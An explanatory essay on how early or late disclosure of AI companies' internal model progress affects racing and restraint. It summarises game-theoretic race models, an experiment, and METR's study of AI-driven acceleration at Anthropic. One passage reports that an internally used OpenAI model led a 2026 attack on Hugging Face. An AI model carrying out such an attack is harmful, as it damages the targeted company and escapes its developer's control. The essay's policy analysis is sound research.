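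Rivals also cannot infer much from a company's silence. Silence would reveal weakness if every company wanted to seem as advanced as possible and could prove its claims, because the leader would publish its results and the runner-up would publish to avoid being taken for a laggard. But a leader may also stay silent if it has something to gain from being underestimated. If Birch hears nothing from Alder for five months, Alder's last training run may have failed, or it may have succeeded and Alder is using the model to build the next one.

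## Does seeing a rival's progress late make racing more likely?

If Birch can't tell whether Alder's silence means a failed training run or a secret success, it may hurry just in case. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies described this kind of pressure in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing the whole field together. They wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The economists Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their race model, restraint gets harder to sustain the longer a firm can develop unseen, but only if the danger from racing is neither too small nor too large.

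### Two firms and a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm in the model chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability, *A*, is the total of its past speeds, so a firm that races for two units of time gains two units of capability. The safety threshold, *X*, is the highest capability that safety research and institutions can handle at that moment. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

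There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard may be constant or rise as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, even if one of them had been careful.

Until then, firm *i* earns profit at the rate

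exp(α*A*<sub>i</sub> − β*A*<sub>j</sub>),

where *A*<sub>j</sub> is its rival's capability. The number α measures how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*. Development itself costs nothing, and a disaster matters to the firms only because it ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the harm to everyone else.

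When both firms pace, developing at speed *g*, their models stay at the threshold and there is no risk. When both race, their models move past the threshold at speed 1 − *g*. If each firm could see the other perfectly, Alder could not get ahead by speeding up, because Birch would match it at once. Alder would therefore be choosing between safe pacing and risky racing for both firms.

### How a lead stays hidden

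Fudenberg and Koh then add a fixed lag, *L*. A model becomes public, earns money and creates danger only *L* units of time after the firm develops it. Each firm knows its own current capability but sees only the capability its rival had *L* units of time ago.

Suppose both firms have always paced, and Alder secretly starts racing at time 0. Until time *L*, Birch sees only models that Alder built while it was still pacing, so Birch continues at speed *g* while Alder moves at speed 1. The gap grows by 1 − *g* per unit of time and reaches *L*(1 − *g*) by the time Birch finds out. Birch then races too, but its top speed is also 1, so it never closes the gap. With *g* = 0.5 and a lag of 2, Alder stays one unit of capability ahead.

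The gap reaches the market between time *L* and time 2*L*, when Alder is releasing models it built at full speed and Birch is still releasing models it built at speed *g*. Birch has been racing internally since time *L*, but customers see the results only from 2*L*. Alder's position therefore improves for a period of length *L* before Birch's response is on sale.

### When restraint survives the lag

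The result is about equilibria, meaning pairs of plans in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own. According to Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4, joint racing is an equilibrium at every lag. If Birch will race whatever happens, its models will cross the threshold regardless of what Alder does, so Alder can't reduce the danger by slowing down and would only lose profit. Prompt disclosure can make restraint possible, but the two firms could still end up racing. The model also doesn't assign a probability to either outcome, so it can't strictly show that seeing a rival's progress late makes racing more likely.

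Whether pacing is an equilibrium as well depends on the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. There are three cases:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag. This cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together, so here the growth is worth the danger.
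- If the effective hazard is at or above that cutoff, and the hazard always stays below (1 − *g*)α, the firms can sustain pacing only when the lag is no longer than a limit, *L*\*.
- If the effective hazard is at least (1 − *g*)α, they can sustain pacing at any lag. This cutoff is the extra growth a firm gets from racing while its rival still paces. Above it, even an unanswered lead isn't worth the danger.

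In the middle case, the threat of racing keeps both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as it has always paced and has seen no sign of its rival speeding up. Otherwise it races forever. A longer lag in seeing a rival's progress delays this punishment, so a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead first. Above the upper cutoff, neither firm needs a threat, and each can pace regardless of what it sees. If the hazard rises with distance from safety, it can eventually exceed the upper cutoff even when the effective hazard is below it. The proposition does not settle that case.

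### A worked example

Fudenberg and Koh give the lag result as a formula, without numbers. If, for illustration, *g* = 0.5, α = 1, β = 0.6, *r* = 0.5 and the hazard is constant at λ = 0.3, the cutoffs are 0.2 and 0.5, so this is the middle case.

The easiest way to compare Alder's options is by how fast its expected profits shrink after discounting. If its profit rate is 1 when the models it is now developing begin to reach the market, and that rate then shrinks at a constant proportional rate *k*, its total profits from then on are worth 1/*k*.

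Under pacing, discounting shrinks profits at a rate of 0.5, and growth adds back *g*(α − β) = 0.2. The net rate is 0.3, so pacing is worth 1/0.3 ≈ 3.33.

If Alder races while Birch still paces, discounting takes 0.5, the danger takes 0.3 and Birch's slow progress takes β*g* = 0.3, while Alder's own progress adds 1. Profits shrink at only 0.1. Once Birch is racing as well, its progress takes 0.6, and the net rate is 0.4. So Alder gets a slow decline for a period of length *L* and then a faster decline than under pacing, for good. The total is

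*B*(*L*) = (1 − e^(−0.1*L*))/0.1 + e^(−0.1*L*)/0.4 = 10 − 7.5e^(−0.1*L*).

Pacing survives while this is no more than 3.33, which means a lag of at most about 1.18.

| Lag | Alder's permanent lead | Value of racing secretly | Value of pacing | Does pacing survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.50 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.87 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.21 | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1.18 | 0.59 | 3.33 | 3.33 | Just |
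| 2 | 1.00 | 3.86 | 3.33 | No |
| 3 | 1.50 | 4.44 | 3.33 | No |

At the limit of 1.18, Alder's lead raises its own earnings by about 42 per cent and cuts Birch's by about 45 per cent, compared with what each would earn if they were level.

The limit depends heavily on the danger. The next table keeps every other number the same.

| Hazard λ | Chance of disaster in one unit of time above the threshold | Longest lag that pacing survives |
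|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 18% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 26% | 1.18 |
| 0.40 | 33% | 2.94 |
| 0.45 | 36% | 4.74 |
| 0.50 | 39% | No limit |

Faster safety research has a similar effect. With λ at 0.3, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 extends the limit from 1.18 to about 2.78. Pacing becomes more profitable because firms can safely move faster, and a secret racer gains less ground on a rival already moving at 0.6.

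These lags are measured in the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, which Fudenberg and Koh don't tie to the calendar. If that time were a year, a limit of 1.18 would be about 14 months, and every lag documented so far for a released model would be within it. If it were three months, the limit would be about three and a half months, and GPT-4's six-month lag would exceed it. The 26 per cent chance of disaster would also be per quarter instead of per year. The example shows how the limit changes with the danger, but not whether today's companies are above or below it.

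### Which lag a law would have to shorten

A disclosure law changes less than *L* does in the model. It might let Birch learn about Heron, Alder's model from the earlier examples, before release, but Heron would still start earning money and creating public danger on its release date. This difference doesn't matter when both firms have the same release delay. In their proof, Fudenberg and Koh set aside the profits that come in before any newly developed model is on sale, since Alder gets those whether it races or paces. All later profit and danger are delayed by the same amount, so the delay cancels out. Only the length of time that Birch keeps pacing after Alder starts to race still matters. If models took 2 units of time to come out but a law made firms disclose them to rivals after 0.5, pacing would survive in the example, as it would with a lag of 0.5.

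The delay that matters is therefore the rival's delay in seeing Alder's progress. A confidential filing with a government office does not shorten that delay, however early it is made. Officials might use the filing to restrain Alder in some other way, but the model does not include a government, so it offers no evidence on how well that would work.

Most existing rules don't change how late rivals see a developer's progress, because they either give early information only to officials or require no public disclosure before release. The EU's list of models with systemic risk could be an exception if the Commission listed a model before it went on sale.

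An early notice would also have to let Birch tell whether Alder is moving at speed 1 or speed *g*. An announcement that Alder had planned a training run above 10^26 operations would fit either speed, because a firm that is pacing also trains new models. Regular test scores for internal models would show much more, since Birch could see how quickly they were rising.

Late public reports might still help by changing what the firms believe about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms know the hazard, λ. Suppose instead that Alder thinks λ is 0.4 and Birch thinks it is 0.25, and that the lag is 1. Alder would be willing to pace, but Birch would expect to gain from racing secretly, and pacing requires both firms. If a safety report on a released model persuaded Birch that λ was really 0.4, the longest lag it would tolerate would rise from 0.56 to 2.94. A credible warning could do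 as much here as a law that cut the lag by several months. A reassuring report, however, would lower Birch's estimate and shorten the lag it would tolerate.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in September 2026 as the key step for making promises to slow down verifiable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that they would check that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether its models behave as intended. Anthropic has since begun working with some, according to his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The lag would shrink only if the evaluators' findings reached competitors and showed how fast the models were improving. Birch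 wouldn't learn that from a report that Alder had kept its safety promises.

A more drastic proposal would almost eliminate the delay before a company sees its rival's progress. *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that once a company starts using a model internally, it should have to let researchers at competing companies use it too. Birch could then learn what Alder had by trying the model. It could also use the model for its own research, which would remove much of Alder's reason to build a better research tool in secret. The essay concedes that this would probably speed up the field in the short term by letting lagging firms back into the race. A regulator would also have trouble checking that Alder was sharing the real model, rather than a weaker or prohibitively expensive one.

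### Unequal rivals and uncertain sightings

Both firms in the model start level and have the same release delay. Real companies' delays differ, and the same algebra suggests that this matters. With unequal delays, the time for which one firm's secret progress goes unanswered in the market is

time until the rival finds out + rival's release delay − own release delay.

Suppose Alder takes six months to release a model, Birch takes one, and each learns of the other's progress only at release. If Alder races secretly, it earns nothing extra until release, and Birch then needs one month to put its answer on sale. If Birch races secretly, Alder needs six months after Birch's release to do the same. The firm that releases quickly therefore has the stronger temptation to race secretly. Early disclosure would do little about this, because even if Alder learned of Birch's progress at once, Birch would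 still have five months on sale without an answer from Alder. Alder could respond by releasing its models sooner, but not if its delay is fixed.

A firm also needs time to act on what it learns. If Birch has to buy chips before it can speed up, the time this takes adds to the lag. In the worked example, a law that let Birch see its rival's true progress after 0.8 units would fail if Birch then needed another 0.5 to respond, since the total of 1.3 is above the limit.

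The threat that sustains pacing also depends on firms seeing each other's progress accurately. The firms in the model see each other's past capability exactly, so neither ever punishes by mistake. A real company relies on leaks, benchmark scores and guesses about a competitor's chips. If Birch mistook an unusually efficient training run by Alder for a secret sprint, the plan would have Birch race forever, and Alder would do the same once it saw Birch racing. A more forgiving plan might avoid that outcome, but it would also weaken the punishment for cheating. News of a rival can also arrive irregularly. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the same two economists, studies a random delay in a model where a firm decides when to stop for good.

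The safety threshold raises a similar problem. In the model, both firms know how fast it rises, so they agree on what pacing means. In practice, Alder might think safety research justified a speed of 0.6 while Birch thought it justified only 0.5. Alder could then be pacing by its own standard and cheating by Birch's, and faster disclosure would only start the dispute sooner. A law or an independent body that announced a common standard would help, whether or not it shortened the lag.

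The assumption that an AI model is harmless and useless until it goes on sale is also doubtful. According to *Could Internal Model Transparency Tame the AI Race*, the model that led the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face was one OpenAI was using only internally. If danger starts with internal use, secret racing is less attractive than the formula suggests, because Alder would run the risk before earning anything from the model. But an internal model can also help to build the next one, which the race model excludes by capping speed at 1. If Alder's hidden progress sped up its research, its lead would exceed *L*(1 − *g*) and keep growing after Birch found out. That would make secrecy more tempting, and leaving out this effect is probably the more serious omission for companies that already use their models to write much of their code.

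### A version measured in months

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) does use calendar time, though it models countries instead of firms. A leading country and a follower have both agreed to pause. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has a "response window" in which to notice and restart before the follower catches up. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up, because most of its early progress comes from copying the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes.

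The more the two countries spend on monitoring, the sooner inspectors are likely to discover a secret advance. Gan assigns each country a value of 3.2 for breaking the agreement undetected, 2.5 for keeping it and 1.0 for an open race. With these payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of detection within the window is enough to deter cheating, because a country that is caught falls from 3.2 to 1.0. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Meeting both conditions requires a window of at least 6.89 months.

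That number has units, unlike *L*\*, but it isn't a better forecast. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a published scenario, and Gan describes the national payoffs as illustrative. If monitoring cost twice as much, the required window would be nearly 14 months, and the agreement would fail on the first day.

The window also matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which waits out the whole pause. After restarting, the leader still reaches the most advanced systems first, at month 39.6. A country that cared only about finishing first would have gained nothing by cheating.

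Rivals have less time when they are more evenly matched. A follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. That is less than the required 6.89 months, so the two countries could not sustain the agreement at those payoffs. Deterring the follower would also take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This case is more relevant to the leading AI companies, whose releases are often only weeks apart, although companies can't inspect one another as countries might.

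Gan's model also complicates writing a reporting deadline into a statute. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheated could move faster each month even with the same capability gap. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two, and it drops below the required 6.89 months at month 18.9. A rule that guaranteed detection within ten months would be quick enough on the first day, but if the follower started cheating a year later, it would already have overtaken the leader by the time anyone found out.

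## Can seeing a rival's progress early make a race more dangerous?

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, earlier news of a rival's progress can only help, because shorter lags make restraint easier to sustain. But in an older model, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the danger grows as competing teams learn more about one another's abilities, and even about their own. Later work showed that early disclosure helps in some races and does harm in others.

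### A race with a single choice

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

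A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams choose once, at the same time, so none can respond to another's choice.

Suppose Alder and Birch know both capabilities, and Alder leads by a gap Δ. Alder wants to be as careful as it can while still winning. If Alder chooses safety *s*, Birch can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ at best. If Birch accepts second place, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is better for Birch whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Alder chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or 1 if the gap is at least as large as *e*.

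Alder cuts more corners when Birch is close behind. With *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, Alder's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 0.6. Birch could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.2, and winning that way would be worth no more to it than coming second (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). With a gap of 0.4, Alder's safety is 0.8 and the risk is 0.2.

To judge a disclosure law, we also need to know what the companies would do without it. Armstrong and colleagues consider two kinds of ignorance. If each company knows only its own capability, a company with capability *c* chooses safety *c*/(1 + *e*), so the least capable companies take the most risk. If neither company knows even its own capability, both choose safety μ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1. With *e* = 0.5 and μ no greater than 1, both choose μ, and the risk is 1 − μ.

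The table gives the risk of disaster when μ = 0.8, *e* = 0.5 and Alder's capability is 0.75.

| What the companies know | Birch at 0.55 (close race) | Birch at 0.35 (wide lead) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 20% | 20% |
| Only their own | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 60% | 20% |

Armstrong and colleagues thought the first row came close to describing teams in 2013, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now measure their unreleased models in detail, so the second row better describes a leading developer under a law that keeps rivals uninformed. In that situation, revealing a close race raises the risk from 50 to 60 per cent, and revealing a wide lead lowers it to 20 per cent.

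A legislature can't know in advance which gap a law will reveal, so the average risk over all possible gaps also matters. The paper's formulas give these averages for two companies with *e* = 0.5.

| μ | Neither capability known | Own capability known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 49% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A high μ means that capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. When companies know only their own capability, a winner that cut corners must be weak, and a weak company wins only if its rival is weak too. When companies also know their rival's capability, the winner cuts corners whenever the rival is close, even if both are strong. As μ rises, the chance that both companies are weak falls faster than the chance that they are close, so disclosure goes from safer to riskier. But with an enmity of 1, disclosure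 is never safer on average.

The number of companies also matters. With μ = 2 and *e* = 0.5, going from two companies to five raises the average risk to about 45 per cent whether or not they can see one another. Risk rises when they can see one another because the best two of five are usually close, and when they can't because each company faces more rivals.

Lower enmity makes disclosure less dangerous, and companies can lower it by agreement. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a pledge to the model, under which the winner gives part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose companies pledge half and regard the donations as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. By their formula, an enmity of 0.5 then has the same effect as one of about 0.31, and the risk in the close race falls from 60 to 36 per cent. They also found that companies often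 have more reason to join such a pledge once they know each other's capabilities. Disclosure could therefore encourage an agreement that reduces the danger disclosure creates, provided the companies trust the winner to pay.

### How surely does a small lead win?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead, and that only the winner's precautions matter. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions, and relaxing the first changes the conclusion about disclosure.

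In their model, which describes two countries, luck also plays a part. If one side's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* measures how "decisive" the race is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. As *m* grows without limit, the higher score always wins, and the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

The effect is clearest when Alder and Birch know they are exactly level. If Alder cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4, and winning is worth *es* more than losing. But Alder would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now faces a greater risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance when *s* = 2/(*me*), with *s* again capped at 1. The table uses *e* = 0.5.

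| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance that a score 0.2 higher wins | Risk when both know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 20% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% |
| 20 | 98% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

If luck matters enough in a race, companies that know they are equally capable take no risks at all, because cutting corners would improve their chances too little. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except when decisiveness, the degree to which a higher score raises the chance of winning, is high. In their main numerical example, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, disclosure becomes riskier when decisiveness (*m*) reaches 6. At that level, a side with a score 0.2 higher would win about 77 per cent of the time. Keeping each side ignorant even of its own capability is always at least as safe as letting it know, but no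 law could impose that on companies that test their own models.

In the race model, every race becomes more dangerous if the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, because each side relies partly on the other's care and takes fewer precautions itself. Frontier AI resembles this case, since several companies run powerful AI systems at once.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their progress, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rushed to catch up. In 1961, it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it led, which fits the theory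 badly.

Sputnik is the opposite case. The Soviet launch in October 1957 showed the United States that it was slightly behind. The United States then put speed first and launched its own satellite within four months. These episodes were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it.

A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published their results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer of how to proceed, and they spent more, published less and worried less about safety. If AI follows the same path, a disclosure law could help early in the race and do harm near the end.

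Nobody has measured decisiveness, *m*, for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is an improved version of an existing one and progress is predictable. In 2023 they leaned towards low decisiveness for AI, citing experts who thought transformative AI was decades away. Since then, steady growth in what models can do has made progress easier to predict, so the race is probably more decisive than they thought. Unexpected jumps such as Anthropic's Mythos are evidence against this, because a rival can't plan to stay ahead of a jump it doesn't foresee.

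### Does a wide lead calm the laggard?

The argument for revealing wide leads assumes that a company far behind will stop trying to win by being reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe moves earned more but raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often, as did players whose opponent had just made one.

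The evidence is modest. The researchers found this pattern only after the data had failed to support their planned hypotheses, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt both competitors. Every pair could see the state of the race, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have made people more careful. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that laggards become more careful when they see how far behind they are.

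Whether a wide gap between rivals is safe may also depend on how hostile they are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models countries deciding when to use a risky technology. In the model, if the two sides are highly hostile, the risk they share falls when the laggard catches up. Revealing a close race between such rivals would therefore not necessarily make it more dangerous.

### When firms can respond to each other

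*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, lets each firm react to what it learns. Two firms develop at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop. A firm that stops can't restart. A disaster can happen only while at least one firm is still developing. A firm that has stopped keeps earning from the technology it has built, so when the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

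If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops at that level can count on its rival to notice and stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns its rival has stopped only after a random delay. The detection rate is ω, so the delay averages 1/ω, or half a unit of time at ω = 2. Until it finds out, a firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has already stopped.

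If detection is too slow, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it is fast enough, both always stop, but they may first go past the limit because each wants the other to stop first. The firm that continues gets ahead during the delay, but a shorter delay makes this lead less valuable, roughly in proportion. Meanwhile, every moment in which both race harms them both. Neither can gain by holding out for long, so the expected overshoot is at most of order 1/ω. Once detection is fast, halving the delay roughly halves the maximum expected overshoot.

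Up to this point, faster detection helps. The complication is trust. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust as the odds that the rival is willing to stop at all. They find three zones:

- When trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- When trust is intermediate, willing firms may stop immediately, but they may also race forever.
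- When trust is high, two willing firms are less likely to race forever the more they trust each other.

Detection speed moves the boundaries between these zones, and its effect depends on how the firms stop. If one firm stops first and hopes the other will follow, faster news helps because the first firm waits less time for a response. If both firms are meant to stop at the same moment without waiting for proof, a firm can cheat by racing on until it confirms that its rival has stopped. Faster news makes this kind of cheating more tempting, and if both firms wait for confirmation, neither stops.

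In one of their examples, the disaster rate is 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each unit of time that the race continues. Trust is 0.09, which means about an 8 per cent chance that the rival would ever stop. The last column applies only when both firms are actually willing to stop.

| Detection rate, ω | Average delay | What can happen | Greatest chance that both race forever |
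|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | Both stop at once, or both race forever | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | Both race forever | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5 | One can stop first and the other follow | 90% |
| 10 | 0.1 | One can stop first and the other follow | 39% |

Early stopping disappears when ω reaches about 0.43 and returns at about 1.79. A law that shortened the delay from 3.3 units to 1 would therefore remove the chance of an early stop, while shortening it further to 0.5 would restore that chance. The chance is small at first, since two willing firms might still race forever 90 per cent of the time.

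This objection to half-measures is valid but narrow. With the other numbers in the example fixed, faster detection does this damage only if each firm believes there is a roughly 7 to 12 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. Above that range, faster detection never removes the chance of an early stop. If the 8 per cent belief were accurate, both firms would be willing to stop less than 1 per cent of the time, and in nearly every other case a firm that never stops would cause the disaster anyway.

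Detecting a rival's progress sooner does serious damage only when firms that are willing to slow down if others do badly underestimate each other's willingness. This could happen. At Davos in January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they favoured slowing down if every competitor did, but a rival might discount such a statement because it is easy to make.

### Could uncertainty help a pause last?

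*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose once between racing and joining a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The paper conjectures that a moratorium would be easier to sustain if the countries were less certain who is ahead. The model doesn't test this, because both countries in it know how far apart they are.

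Their formulas support the conjecture in at least one case, where the winner takes everything, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and the contest is fairly predictable (their uncertainty setting is 0.1). The question is how bad a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe win, before a country prefers to keep pausing while its rival pauses.

| What the countries know | Cost of catastrophe needed for both to keep pausing |
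|---|---|
| They are level | 1.6 |
| One leads by 0.2 | 3.6 |
| One leads by 0.2, but neither knows which | 0.7 |

A country that knows it is behind has the most reason to break the pause, since it will probably lose otherwise. If it doesn't know who is ahead, it has less reason to do so, because there is an even chance that it already leads and has little to gain from racing. Revealing the gap removes this reason for restraint from the country that is behind.

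A wide lead is therefore worse for a pause than a close race, the reverse of the result in *Racing to the Precipice*. Armstrong and colleagues study how careful the winner will be, while the question here is whether the laggard will break the pause.

### Publishing the work instead of the score

In all of these models, companies can see a rival's position, but this doesn't help them match it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers much stronger disclosure, in which every company publishes its research findings as soon as it has them. All the companies then work from the same technology, so none gains a lead by speeding up. Each company's research also advances everyone's AI models, so the company takes into account all the danger it adds instead of only its own share.

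In Gan's illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they chose their pace jointly, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. In the model, full and immediate publication slows them to that pace. Gan admits that real publication comes late, leaves out private research and reaches foreign rivals. A company that published only part of its work could still build a lead with the rest. Published findings might also help criminals or hostile governments, a risk the model leaves out.

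On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, the accord could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much from moving faster as it did before.

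### Matching the results to laws

The table matches the results to kinds of disclosure law. "Single choice" means a company can't respond to what its rivals do, and "over time" means it can.

| Type of law | Result | Play | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test scores for unreleased models | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Single choice | More dangerous if the companies are close and a small lead usually wins; often safer otherwise |
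| Public test scores for unreleased models | Fudenberg and Koh | Over time | Restraint is easier to sustain |
| Prompt public notice that a company has stopped | *Racing to Ruin* | Over time | Less overshoot, but possible harm when trust is very low |
| Public ranking of rivals during a pause | Roussel and colleagues | Single choice | The laggard has more reason to break the pause |
| Immediate publication of research findings | Gan | Single choice | Slower race |
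| Confidential report to a government | Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known | Single choice | No change, since rivals learn nothing |

None of the laws in force requires the first kind of report. The EU's public list could reveal a model's existence before release, but it would show little about how good the model is. Under release-time rules, the gap that rivals eventually see may even mislead them about who is ahead.

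The quarterly rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 came closest to requiring companies to give notice when they stop, because a company would have had to keep confirming that it had nothing to report. If those confidential confirmations had been published, rivals would have learned roughly what firms in *Racing to Ruin* need to know, though only every three months and only about runs above the threshold.

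Models in which companies choose once and models in which they choose repeatedly give different results, partly because restraint can be rewarded only if there is a later round. If companies choose once, news of a close rival shows a company only how hard it must compete. If they choose repeatedly, the same news can also show that the rival is holding back, which gives the company a reason to hold back too. Companies that release new AI models every few weeks are choosing repeatedly, so for most of the race the case for early disclosure is stronger than the case against it. That case weakens if one AI model could give its maker an irreversible lead. A company close to building such a model would have no later round to consider, and news that a rival was just as close could push it to skip its last safety tests.

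## Can a government learn early without informing rivals?

Early public news of a rival's progress can steady a race or speed it up, and a lawmaker usually can't know in advance which it will do. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by having companies report early to officials in confidence and later to the public. The Commerce Department's proposed 2024 rule would have worked this way for training runs, and California's SB 53 now does so on a small scale for risks from internal use.

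Commerce never finished its rule and few people can see California's summaries, so neither offers much of a test. The best-documented case of early confidential access is METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026. METR is not a government office, and Anthropic invited it in, but it saw the sort of evidence an official would want. Anthropic then had to decide how much of that evidence to make public.

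### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the study by the news site Bot Mutiny. The team held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data, including staff numbers and figures on the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

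Anthropic could turn down individual requests from METR, which worked only from records and interviews. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the study, METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. The records did include the date a model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which an outsider needs to measure the disclosure lag. SB 53 does not require a company to report that date, even in confidence.

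METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), reports that METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, holding progress back. AI could not yet do the most important parts of model training on its own, but staff described "signs of life".

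The published evidence for the doubling is fairly imprecise. METR's main analysis of a combined benchmark index put progress at 1.9 times the old rate, while other analyses of the same scores gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for that gap: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Even if researchers can set up experiments faster, they may still have to wait for training runs.

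METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said this left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

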